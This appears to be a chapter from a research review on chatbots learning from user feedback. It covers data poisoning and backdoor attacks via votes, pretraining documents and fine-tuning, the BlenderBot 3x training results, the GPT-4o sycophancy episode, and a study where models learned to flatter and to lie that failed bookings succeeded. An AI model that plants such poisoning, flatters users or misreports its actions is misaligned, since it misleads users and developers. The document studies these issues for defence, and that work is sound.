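In their second experiment, Ju and colleagues tested the two kinds of filter on 527 messages that members of the public had sent to BlenderBot 3 in 81 conversations. Paid workers identified the bad messages by majority vote. For several values of α, the filter that considered a user's other messages was better at finding these messages than the filter that judged each message separately.

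The experiment used a safety classifier that other researchers had already trained on separate data. BlenderBot 3's trolls had no influence on the classifier, so they couldn't teach it that abuse was safe. This suggests that judging users' messages with a model that has not learned from those users could avoid the gaslight problem.

The experiment measured only how well the filters found bad messages. Ju and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the remaining messages, although Meta's researchers later used similar filters for BlenderBot 3x, a successor. Many of the bad messages were not rude, and a safety classifier is not designed to find messages like that.

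The trolls in SafetyMix also made no effort to hide. A real troll could label messages honestly for a while to build up a good record, or open a new account for each attack. If hundreds of people each sent a bot one or two abusive messages, as could have happened with Tay, a filter would have little history by which to judge each person. Ju and colleagues acknowledged that trolls behave differently on different services and gave Tay and XiaoIce as an example. They also said they had not studied repeated rounds of training, in which one round's mistakes might affect the next.

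Later evidence suggests that such mistakes can build up. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, retrained small language models every night on the day's attempts at tasks such as online shopping. When the system mistook polite thanks for success, three of five models collapsed. Across 97 two-week runs, models usually ended up worse when more of their training examples were failures. The simulated users were polite, so removing trolls alone would not prevent this problem.

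### One user's votes

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that training a chatbot on users' votes, instead of training it to imitate users, protects it less than it seems to. In their attack, a user prompts a language model so that it sometimes gives a false answer and sometimes a true one, then gives a thumbs up to the false answers. If the developer later trains on the votes, the model may start to give the false answer to people who have never seen the attacker's prompts.

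Hillel and colleagues simulated the votes and tested the attack mainly on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights. In the basic experiment, they trained it on 2,000 rated replies, 90% from ordinary feedback and 10% from an attacker trying to teach the model that an imaginary animal called a wag was real. The model chose the false statement about wags in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the training and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker worded the prompts.

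The researchers also tested the attack with false financial news. Before the attack, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time. The attack raised this to 80.7%. When they mixed 100 of the attacker's votes with 10,000 ordinary ones, the rate was still 73%. They concluded that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of bad votes rather than their share of the total.

The effects were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, as it does in most real conversations. When asked an open question about a wag or the news, the model went back to its original answers in nearly all the experiments. In a preliminary test with 10,000 votes, half of them from the attacker, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Most companies would notice if half their feedback promoted one claim. To give a false statement as the answer to an open question, the model has to rate it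 above everything else it might say, not just slightly above the true statement, as in a multiple-choice question.

Insecure computer code was an exception. After training on 200 bad votes out of 2,000, the model included a known security flaw in 60% of its answers to open programming tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can more easily reinforce something a model can already do than teach it a fact that contradicts its earlier training. Votes would then be a poor way to spread an invented story, but they might make a model more abusive if it had already been trained on a lot of abusive text from the internet. Hillel and colleagues did not test whether votes have this effect on abuse.

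They repeated the wag experiment with direct preference optimisation, a common method of training a model on pairs of better and worse replies. They describe the result as comparable, but report an effect of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. How a developer uses the votes therefore seems to matter a great deal.

The study does not show that one person could do this to a commercial chatbot, because the models were small and the researchers did not test any company's safeguards. But GPT-5, a much larger model from OpenAI, produced the attacker's false statement 43% of the time when they prompted it in the same way. So an attacker could get false replies to vote for, but the researchers could not train GPT-5 on the votes. They also did not try removing suspicious users. A filter like Ju and colleagues' might flag an account that had voted 100 times for the same odd claim,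 unless the attacker spread the votes over many accounts.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a few trolls can influence a model even when honest users greatly outnumber them. The team came from organisations including the UK government's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. They studied pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from public websites.

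The researchers wanted to plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only when the model's context includes a particular phrase. Here, the phrase would make the model produce gibberish. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They added to each model's training text 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked the phrase to gibberish. They trained 72 models, including repeats and some with extra or reduced amounts of clean text.

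One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked for every size of model. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text. If an attacker had needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, larger models would have been harder to poison.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later and much shorter training that turns a model into an assistant. Fine-tuning is closer to what happens when a developer trains on conversations. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model from Meta to refuse harmful requests, but included some poisoned examples in which a certain phrase made it comply. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000. In *PoisonForge*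 (2026), attacks on 12 models succeeded 38.8% of the time on average with ten poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of 1,000.

In its account of the 250-document result, Anthropic cautioned that the backdoor was simple and low-stakes, and that nobody knew whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues had not tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that companies give their models, but found that more training on clean text gradually weakened one kind of backdoor.

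The result also applies less directly to Tay than it might appear. The gibberish backdoor depends on a phrase that hardly anyone else uses, so the clean text contains almost nothing that would teach the model a different response to it. A troll who wants a chatbot to insult Muslims in ordinary conversations has a harder job, because the model also learns from everything else people have written about Muslims. The result therefore doesn't show that 250 messages could make a modern chatbot bigoted.

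Two studies from 2026 support this distinction. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested backdoors with trigger phrases and found that they could survive several later stages of training, especially in larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested an attack with no trigger, in which comments in public discussions favour one of two names or things. When these comments made up 0.1% of the training text, the smallest model's preference for the favoured one rose from 55.3% to 73.9%. After fine-tuning, this model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. All the models in this study were small by commercial standards, with at most 1.3 billion weights.

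The number of documents needed to poison a model may also vary more than the title of Souly and colleagues' paper suggests. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text depends on its size and how far it is through training.

### Learning during the conversation

Anthropic called data poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". An attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. But this helps only if the developer has time to inspect them, which online learning may not allow.

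In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured how much online learning helps an attacker. They sent the same hostile messages to two copies of each of four open models. One copy kept its weights fixed, and the other updated a small set of extra weights after each message. On average, the fixed copies complied with the final harmful request in 34% of conversations and the learning copies in 47%. The attacks therefore often worked through the model's context alone, but they worked more often when the model also learned from the messages.

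The updates lasted only until the conversation ended, so they would not have affected anyone else. If a service made such updates to weights shared by all its users, the extra harm could spread to people who had done nothing to provoke it.

A safety classifier that read the incoming messages flagged every hostile conversation before the final request, so a developer could have used it to stop the updates in time. A second detector, which looked for statistical signs of unsafe learning, missed every successful attack on the one model for which Feng and colleagues describe its results. The hostile messages were easier for the classifier to flag than false financial news would be, because they were about openly harmful subjects, whereas a polite lie about share prices contains nothing unsafe.

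### Checking the people who give feedback

Developers can't rely on ordinary tests of a finished model to reveal poisoning. In Hillel and colleagues' main experiments, the model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed after the attack. The poisoned models in *PoisonForge* stayed within one percentage point of their original scores on three standard tests. A backdoor is even harder to find this way, since the tester would have to guess the phrase that triggers it. Developers therefore have good reason to check feedback before training on it.

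*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) proposes recording how quickly feedback arrives and comparing it with the usual pattern to spot sudden changes. A fivefold jump in top ratings for one product, all from the same region, would be a reason to investigate. This might catch a rush of users from a forum like 4chan, but it would be less likely to catch someone who voted a few times a day for months.

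Developers can also estimate how far to trust each person. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that compares people's ratings, scores each person's reliability and gives more weight to reliable raters in training. This resembles Ju and colleagues' scoring method, though it was designed for inconsistent raters, not trolls. It works best when each rating comes with an identifier for the rater. One of the study's two datasets had no identifiers, and the researchers' substitute may have made the scores less accurate. A company that removes users' identities to protect their privacy could face the same difficulty, unless it filters the feedback before removing them.

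Removing unreliable people can also change which opinions a model learns. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined ratings of how harmful various prompts were and found that people who rated inconsistently tended to see less harm. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. People's backgrounds and views explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the study found no simple group of bad raters to exclude. It also did not determine whether removing or discounting these raters would produce a better reward model.

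Honest users can look unreliable too. *WildReward* (2026), which extracted feedback from real conversations with language models, found people complaining when a model had correctly refused a request. A filter that checked such a complaint against a safety classifier might mistake the user for a troll.

Some researchers have instead tried to make training less sensitive to bad votes. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) presents a method meant to tolerate a limited number of reversed preferences, including those chosen by an attacker. According to the paper, earlier work on training from a fixed set of preferences mostly dealt with random mistakes rather than attackers who wanted a particular result. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that it is hard for attackers to predict what reversing preferences will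 do, because preferences affect the trained model only indirectly.

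## BlenderBot 3x, the model trained on the public's conversations

Meta later trained BlenderBot 3x, a new version of its bot, on conversations from the public website. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, compared several ways of using these conversations. In one, the bot imitated everything its users had typed, as people usually assume Tay did.

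### Who talked to the bot

Xu and colleagues studied 227,637 conversations from the launch on 5 August 2022 to 17 November, all from people who had agreed to share them. The conversations contained about 2.5 million messages from users and 2.8 million from the bot.

The researchers called a conversation adversarial if the website's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this test, 60,128 conversations (26%) were adversarial. Xu and colleagues put the share at around 30% of participants, although their table counts conversations, not people. They admitted that the 5% limit was fairly arbitrary. The average conversation had 23 messages, so two flagged messages were enough to make it adversarial. The share rises to 42% with a limit of 2%, and to 47% with a limit of 1%.

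Paid workers then judged about 13,000 of the messages, with three workers voting on each.

| Conversations | Users' messages judged good | Users' messages judged inappropriate | Bot's messages judged good | Bot's messages judged inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.4% | 4.8% | 85.5% | 0.6% |
| Adversarial | 45.5% | 23.0% | 77.2% | 2.4% |
| All | 66.3% | 10.3% | 83.1% | 1.1% |

The bot behaved better than the public even in standard conversations. It was about four times as likely to say something inappropriate in an adversarial conversation as in a standard one, probably because users were goading it or being abusive themselves. But training it to imitate all these users would still have given it worse examples than its own replies.

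### How reliable the ratings were

Only 31% of users ever gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) watched 40 paid participants use the bot and found one likely reason. Participants generally said they were willing to give feedback, but some did not want to interrupt the conversation to do it. One said, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it."

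Xu and colleagues had paid workers judge replies that users had already rated, without relying on the users' verdicts.

| What the user did | Replies that paid workers judged good |
|---|---|
| Gave a thumbs up | 89.7% |
| Gave no rating | 82.5% |
| Gave a thumbs down for another reason | 70.5% |
| Called the reply nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Called the reply inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Called the reply off topic | 38.4% |

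The workers thought nearly half of the replies that users called inappropriate were acceptable, so training the bot to avoid all of them could have taught it to avoid acceptable replies too. A thumbs up added little information, since the workers also liked most of the unrated replies.

The complaints that the workers disagreed with were not necessarily malicious. People often disagree about whether a reply is good, and a user may object to something that a stranger reading it later does not notice. In adversarial conversations, the workers approved of 50.0% of the replies that users had called inappropriate, compared with 44.0% in standard conversations. The gap is small, so Xu and colleagues concluded that many people who were hostile to the bot still rated it honestly. The simulated trolls in Ju and colleagues' SafetyMix test were much more deceptive, giving the wrong label 80% of the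 time.

### Predicting what people would approve of

The researchers trained a reward model to predict such judgements and tested it on messages about which all three paid workers had agreed.

Training on the public's 94,428 ratings gave an accuracy of 80.7%. Removing unreliable users with one of Ju and colleagues' filters raised this to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 judgements from paid workers gave 88.8%, and combining these with the filtered public ratings gave 89.2%.

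Each of the paid workers' judgements was far more useful than a rating from the public. In a separate comparison, a reward model trained on 1,931 of the workers' judgements scored 82.5%, slightly better than one trained on all the public's ratings. Adding the public's ratings to more than 19,000 of the workers' judgements improved the score by just 0.1 points. However, the test favours the workers because their judgements also supplied the correct answers.

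Most of the later experiments used a version also trained on existing collections of safe and unsafe messages. It was slightly less accurate overall, at 87.5%, but distinguished safe messages from unsafe ones 98.2% of the time.

The public had rated only about 4% of the bot's messages, but the reward model could rate all of them, as well as any new replies from a later version of the bot.

### The Cringe loss

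Ordinary training teaches a model to imitate every example, so it cannot make use of replies that people disliked. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to learn from such replies. A loss is a number that measures how far a model is from doing what its developers want, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce it.

The method goes through a rejected reply word by word (strictly, by tokens, which can be parts of words). At each point, the model gives every possible next word a score, and words with higher scores are more likely to appear. The method takes the model's highest-scoring words, leaves out the rejected one and picks one of the others at random, favouring those with higher scores. It then compares the two:

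loss = log(1 + e^(r − a))

Here r is the score of the rejected word and a is the score of the alternative. If r is 3 and a is 1, the loss is about 2.13. If training reverses the two scores, the loss falls to about 0.13. The model therefore learns to rank the rejected word below something else it might have said. The developers add this loss to the ordinary loss for good replies and choose how much weight to give it.

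The alternative comes from the model itself, so nobody has to write a better reply, but that alternative may not be good. The method also penalises every word in a rejected reply, including harmless words around an insult.

Adolphs and colleagues recommended repeating the process. The developers train the model, have it write new replies, label these as good or bad with a classifier, and train it again on the larger collection. The second round can correct mistakes that the model started making only after the first.

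### Imitating users made the bot worse

Xu and colleagues tested different training methods on the version of BlenderBot 3 with 3 billion weights. They scored each resulting bot by the share of its replies that the reward model predicted people would judge good, and by F1, which measured how closely the bot's wording overlapped with reference answers supplied by members of the research lab.

| What the researchers added to the training | Replies the reward model judged good | F1 |
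|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original BlenderBot 3) | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Other public dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.29 |
| All the users' messages, for the bot to imitate | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| All the bot's own messages, for it to imitate | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| The public's ratings, used directly | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Labels from a reward model trained only on the public's ratings | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Good labels only, from the main reward model | 90.3% | 16.64 |
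| Good and bad labels, from the main reward model | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, for two rounds | 94.5% | 17.76 |

In their discussion, Xu and colleagues give the two-round score as 90.4%, but this is a misprint that repeats the score after one round.

The third row is the closest anyone has come to testing the usual story about Tay, in which a bot learns from whatever the public types and gets worse. The researchers used the users' messages without selecting among them or checking whether anyone had approved of them. About a tenth of the messages were inappropriate, and a third were bad in some way. The bot got worse, scoring 4.3 points below the original and 3.9 points below the second row. The second comparison is fairer because the researchers had kept those other datasets in the training.

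That is a much smaller change than the one people attribute to Tay. But the score covers all kinds of faults, and Xu and colleagues did not report how often this version was abusive. Trolls may not have caused all of the decline. Users ignored the bot's previous message more often than they wrote something inappropriate, and a bot that copied this habit would also score badly. The researchers suggested that users' messages might be poor training for a bot's side of the conversation. They trained the bot offline and mixed the messages with millions of other examples. An organised group attacking a bot that learned online might have had a larger effect.

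Using the public's ratings directly helped only a little, and the bot's F1 score fell. The bot did much better when the researchers trained a reward model on the same kind of ratings, without the paid workers' judgements, and used it to label all the replies. This gave the bot far more examples to learn from, and may have smoothed out some of the mistakes in individual ratings.

The highest scores may be inflated because the main reward model both supplied the training labels and scored the results. A bot could have raised its score by learning the reward model's quirks. The F1 scores moved in the same direction but by much less.

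### Better replies were not safer replies

Xu and colleagues next tested whether the bot had become safer. They sorted conversations into four levels of hostility, from those in which the safety classifier had flagged nothing to those in which it had flagged at least 5% of the messages. They had each version of the bot reply, then used an improved safety classifier to count the unsafe replies.

After training with the reward model's labels, the bot's general score rose from 83.3% to 90.4%, but the share of its replies that were safe at the hardest level fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Safety at the other levels barely changed. Xu and colleagues suggested that the reward model was judging many qualities at once and may have labelled some unsafe replies as good.

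The researchers then tried several kinds of separate safety training:

- **Penalising unsafe replies.** They used the Cringe loss on replies that the classifier had flagged. Safety at the hardest level rose only to 64.8%, and the general score dropped to 71.3%. The bot often became incoherent, apparently because it had learned what to avoid without learning what to say instead.
- **Teaching one safe reply.** They trained the bot to answer unsafe messages with "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" Safety reached 99.4%, but the bot used the line so often that its general score collapsed to 39.7%.
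- **Varying the safe reply.** They put the subject of the user's last message into the line and used several versions of it. The bot was just as safe, and its general score recovered to 87.7%.
- **Teaching when not to use it.** They also used the Cringe loss to discourage these lines in safe conversations. Safety was 99.6%, and the general score returned to 90.4%.

The second version had much the same problem as Microsoft's Zo, which changed the subject whenever someone mentioned being Muslim. The last version shows that a bot can learn to deflect hostile messages without deflecting other messages. However, the researchers used the same classifier to choose the unsafe training examples and to count the unsafe replies, so the 99.6% figure is probably too high. Users could also find a safe change of subject unhelpful.

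The public's conversations made the safety classifier more useful. The original, trained on other datasets, scored 51.4 out of 100 at identifying unsafe messages from the website. After the researchers added examples from the website to its training data, it scored 98.4. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because any unsafe reply that reached a user was one the original classifier had missed. On one of the four older tests, the classifier's score fell from 86.2 to 78.7.

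### The full-size model

To make BlenderBot 3x, the researchers trained the 175-billion-weight model for three rounds. They labelled replies with both the reward model and the new safety classifier, and left out approved examples from users who had sent unsafe messages. After the first round, they noticed that the reward model was failing to flag replies with repeated phrases or poor punctuation, so they wrote rules to catch these.

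Paid workers then judged each version's replies in 213 conversations. They rated 85.3% of the original bot's replies good, 88.7% after one round, 90.9% after two and 94.4% after three. The share they called inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. This is stronger evidence than the small model's scores because people did the judging.

But the reward model had also learned largely from paid workers, so BlenderBot 3x was in effect trained to satisfy the same kind of judges. The researchers also chose only conversations in which the earlier messages were safe. The test therefore gives little indication of how the large model would behave with trolls, and the detailed results for hostile conversations come from the small model.

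Meta also tried BlenderBot 3x on its public website. Users gave a thumbs up to 3.47% of its messages, compared with 2.12% for the original, and a thumbs down to 1.40%, compared with 1.63%. They called 0.07% of its messages inappropriate, down from 0.15%, but called a larger share nonsensical or repetitive. These results cover only 957 conversations. At the website's average of about 12 bot messages per conversation, users probably called fewer than 20 messages inappropriate. Both versions used the new safety classifier, so the comparison leaves out any benefit from replacing the old one.

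### Hostile users and the press

Xu and colleagues observed that people who tried the bot through Shuster and colleagues' advertisements before the launch were much less hostile than those who came later. After the launch, many more conversations were about divisive political issues, Facebook, Meta and Mark Zuckerberg. The researchers attributed this partly to news articles and social media posts about the bot.

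This is plausible because reporters had written about the bot's opinions of Zuckerberg and the 2020 election, and readers may have gone to the website to get similar answers. Meta had collected 70,000 conversations by the Monday after the launch, so the later dataset may contain an unusually large number from the days when the bot was in the news.

However, Xu and colleagues gave no figures for the change, and the available ones do not clearly support it. Paid workers classed about 13% of users' messages in the early trial as rude or inappropriate, and 10.3% after the launch. The researchers chose the two samples differently, so the percentages may not be comparable. People who click on an advertisement may also differ from those who look for a chatbot themselves.

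Xu and colleagues thought the website's design also mattered. Players of Meta's fantasy game LIGHT had mostly behaved well, perhaps because the game rewarded them for playing a character. BlenderBot 3 had a simple cartoon face, and Behrooz and colleagues tested its effect by hiding it from half of their 40 participants. Those who saw the face rated the bot better on nearly every question, although most did not think the face had affected them. The participants were paid 100 dollars each to take part, so few were likely to be trolls.

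### The end of the demo

It is unclear when or why Meta closed the website. Meta tested BlenderBot 3x there after training it on conversations up to 17 November 2022, so the site was still open after that date. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) uses conversations that run until January 2023. The public therefore had access for at least five months, whereas Tay lasted 16 hours. Nothing in Meta's papers suggests that abuse forced it to end the experiment, and Xu and colleagues hoped that others would repeat it with a more committed community of users.

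Meta published the conversations that people had agreed to share. The dataset held more than 353,000 conversations, with about 155,000 pieces of feedback, according to the project page by Xu and colleagues. The researchers believed it was the first public dataset of its kind.

Pang and colleagues used this dataset to look for feedback in the behaviour of people who had not rated anything. They had a smaller BlenderBot write 20 possible replies to a message, then used a classifier to choose the one most likely to produce a certain reaction. Choosing replies likely to keep the user talking did not make people prefer the bot, but it increased the share of controversial replies from 17.0% to 24.5% and of unfriendly ones from 9.0% to 12.5%. The researchers suspected that the bot was provoking users into answering.

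Choosing replies likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words worked better. Paid workers preferred these replies to the original bot's by 9.5 percentage points, and the share of controversial replies fell to 8.5%. A bot can therefore become more unpleasant even without trolls if its developers measure success by how long people keep talking to it. Microsoft had judged XiaoIce largely by that measure.

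### Learning from complaints instead of ratings

Jason Weston and Jing Xu, two of the BlenderBot 3x researchers, returned to the subject in 2025 with Jin and colleagues. The team trained a Meta Llama model with 8 billion weights on replies rewritten in response to users' complaints. The complaints came from archived ChatGPT conversations, so Meta did not need to open another chatbot to the public.

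Most of the improvement again came from filtering. The researchers used a reward model to discard any rewrite that scored lower than the original answer, and applied a second filter for overall quality. With both filters, the model improved by 23.4 percentage points on a test of how well it satisfied particular users, and by 17.7 points on standard instruction-following tests. Without them, it improved by only 2.5 and 3.3 points. The unfiltered data included harmful feedback and complaints that contradicted the user's earlier request.

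The team also found that training on conversations with 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten people. A developer who removes too many users as unreliable could lose some of the benefit of this variety.

In a small check, human judges preferred the trained models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons, depending on the method. But the researchers had replaced ChatGPT's side of the archived conversations with answers from Llama, to avoid training one company's model on another's writing. The users' complaints were therefore about the replaced answers, though the new ones may have had similar faults. The tests covered personal preferences, instructions and reasoning, but not safety.

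The BlenderBot 3x team expected people to give more feedback if they knew that a model would learn from it. That knowledge could encourage trolls as well as helpers. The team also believed that a model continually updated from its own users' conversations would improve much more than one trained on a fixed dataset, but left that experiment to future work.

Other researchers have continued to look for approval and disapproval in ordinary messages. *WildReward*, from February 2026, sorts users' messages by how satisfied the user seems. When a message is hard to interpret, such as "Okay, next question", the labelling instructions allow the labeller to judge the chatbot's answer instead. A good answer can then count as mildly positive feedback, and a misleading or unsafe one as negative, even though the user expressed no opinion of it.

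## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and thumbs-up feedback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default language model, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users. This was a case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when the belief conflicts with the facts or good sense. Nobody had attacked the system. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which most users had presumably given in good faith.

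### Four days in April

OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported this exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

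By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a mistake. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a company puts in the model's context), which reduced the flattery without changing the weights. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and the longer one on 2 May.

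The rollback did not fully fix the problem. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than the version before it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also reported that the *Times* had identified almost 50 people who went through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine ended up in hospital. The cases were spread over months, so an update that lasted about four days cannot explain most of them.

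### What OpenAI had changed

OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good replies written by people or by other models. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. Different signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe and liked by users, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

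The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. Other changes included fresher training data and adjustments to how the model used memory. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not say what the primary signal measured. OpenAI thought the thumbs data had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

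OpenAI did not work out how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. It could have found out by training versions that each left out one change and comparing them, but it reported no such test in either of its accounts. The *Times* gave a simpler explanation, that OpenAI's teams had traced the flattery to too much weight on exchanges that users liked. But GG was already too flattering before the April update added its new signal, so that signal cannot be the whole cause. Earlier versions may have learned from thumbs in another way, since OpenAI's first account described thumbs feedback as a regular part of its training.

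### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI had time to inspect the new version before release and ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good. None of the tests it used for release decisions measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and OpenAI's published principles for the model included avoiding sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

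OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between two replies, and how much they used ChatGPT. The new version, known internally as HH, did well. Four employees told the *Times* that people were also more likely to come back to it daily. But the test measured much the same thing that OpenAI had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to win users' approval should do well on it whether or not its replies were good.

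Expert testers, who chat with each model before release, were less happy. OpenAI wrote that some of them had said the model "felt" slightly off, but that they had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. The *Times* described a clearer warning. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. In both accounts, the good numbers from users outweighed the testers' impressions, and OpenAI later called its decision to launch "the wrong call".

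### How approval can outweigh accuracy

Suppose a user asks whether to put their savings into a weak business plan. One possible reply explains what is wrong with the plan, and another praises it. Each reply's total score is a weighted average of a primary signal, which rates its quality, and a second signal, which predicts its chance of a thumbs up. Giving the second signal more weight can turn the model towards flattery.

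| Reply | Quality score | Chance of a thumbs up | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training reinforces the accurate reply at 20% and the flattering one at 50%, although the replies and the users' opinions are the same. The switch happens at 37.5%. Developers can cross this threshold by accident, because adding a new signal reduces the relative influence of all the old ones.

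Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics of this effect. In an idealised form of training, each reply's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the reply's total reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose the model in the example starts out equally likely to give either reply, and β is 10. The chance of flattery falls from 50% to 20% when approval counts for 20% of the reward, and rises to 73% when approval counts for 50%. If approval counts for 50% and β is 30, the chance rises to 95%. Training therefore turns a modest difference in reward into a large difference in how often the model gives each reply. The effect is small if the model almost never flatters to begin with, because training has little flattery to amplify.

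Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others. So training on human preferences can also make a model more likely to correct people, if the reward model scores corrections higher.

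Shapira and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, since someone with a mistaken belief may prefer a reply that shares it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users judging replies to their own prompts.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta has measured, with real users, how a chatbot changes when its training gives more weight to approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart, or "Love", reactions that people could add to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages got one. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart, then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety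 a weight of 0.3, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

Each version then answered at least a million prompts from the public. The 0.1 version got 9.7% more hearts than the version that ignored them, and the 0.3 version got 28% more. Both scored lower for helpfulness and safety in offline tests, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The most visible change was a more "positive and bubbly" tone. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began ending its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often gave a heart when closing a conversation.

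This is better evidence about weighting than the GPT-4o episode, because Meta changed only one thing. But a bubbly reply can still be accurate, and a fall in a helpfulness score does not necessarily mean the model agreed with more false claims.

### When only a few users reward bad advice

GPT-4o's flattery was obvious to many people, who complained at once. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already tested whether a model could learn to misbehave only with the people who would reward it.

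They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights, which had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Another language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the model on these, and repeated the process. They did this in four settings:

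- **Therapy.** Users wanted support for a harmful habit, and the model learned to encourage it. It told a fictional pharmacist with a lottery addiction that her plan to take medicine from work and sell it was "a clever one".
- **Bookings.** Users asked for a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always failed. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of it.
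- **Advice.** Users wondered whether to try something risky, such as gambling, and the model learned to leave out the dangers.
- **Politics.** Users asked leading questions, and the model learned to agree with even extreme views.

These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training. At first, every simulated user rewarded them. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded good advice and a minority rewarded encouragement of their harmful habits. The context included notes on each user's character, which described those in the minority as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else proper advice.

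The model learned to treat gullible users differently even without being told who they were. In another test, half of the users rewarded encouragement, and only their favourite colour distinguished them from the rest. The model learned to give bad advice to people who liked red. When the two groups started with identical descriptions and messages, only the rest of the conversation could distinguish them. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who would reward it and in 20% of those with users who would not.

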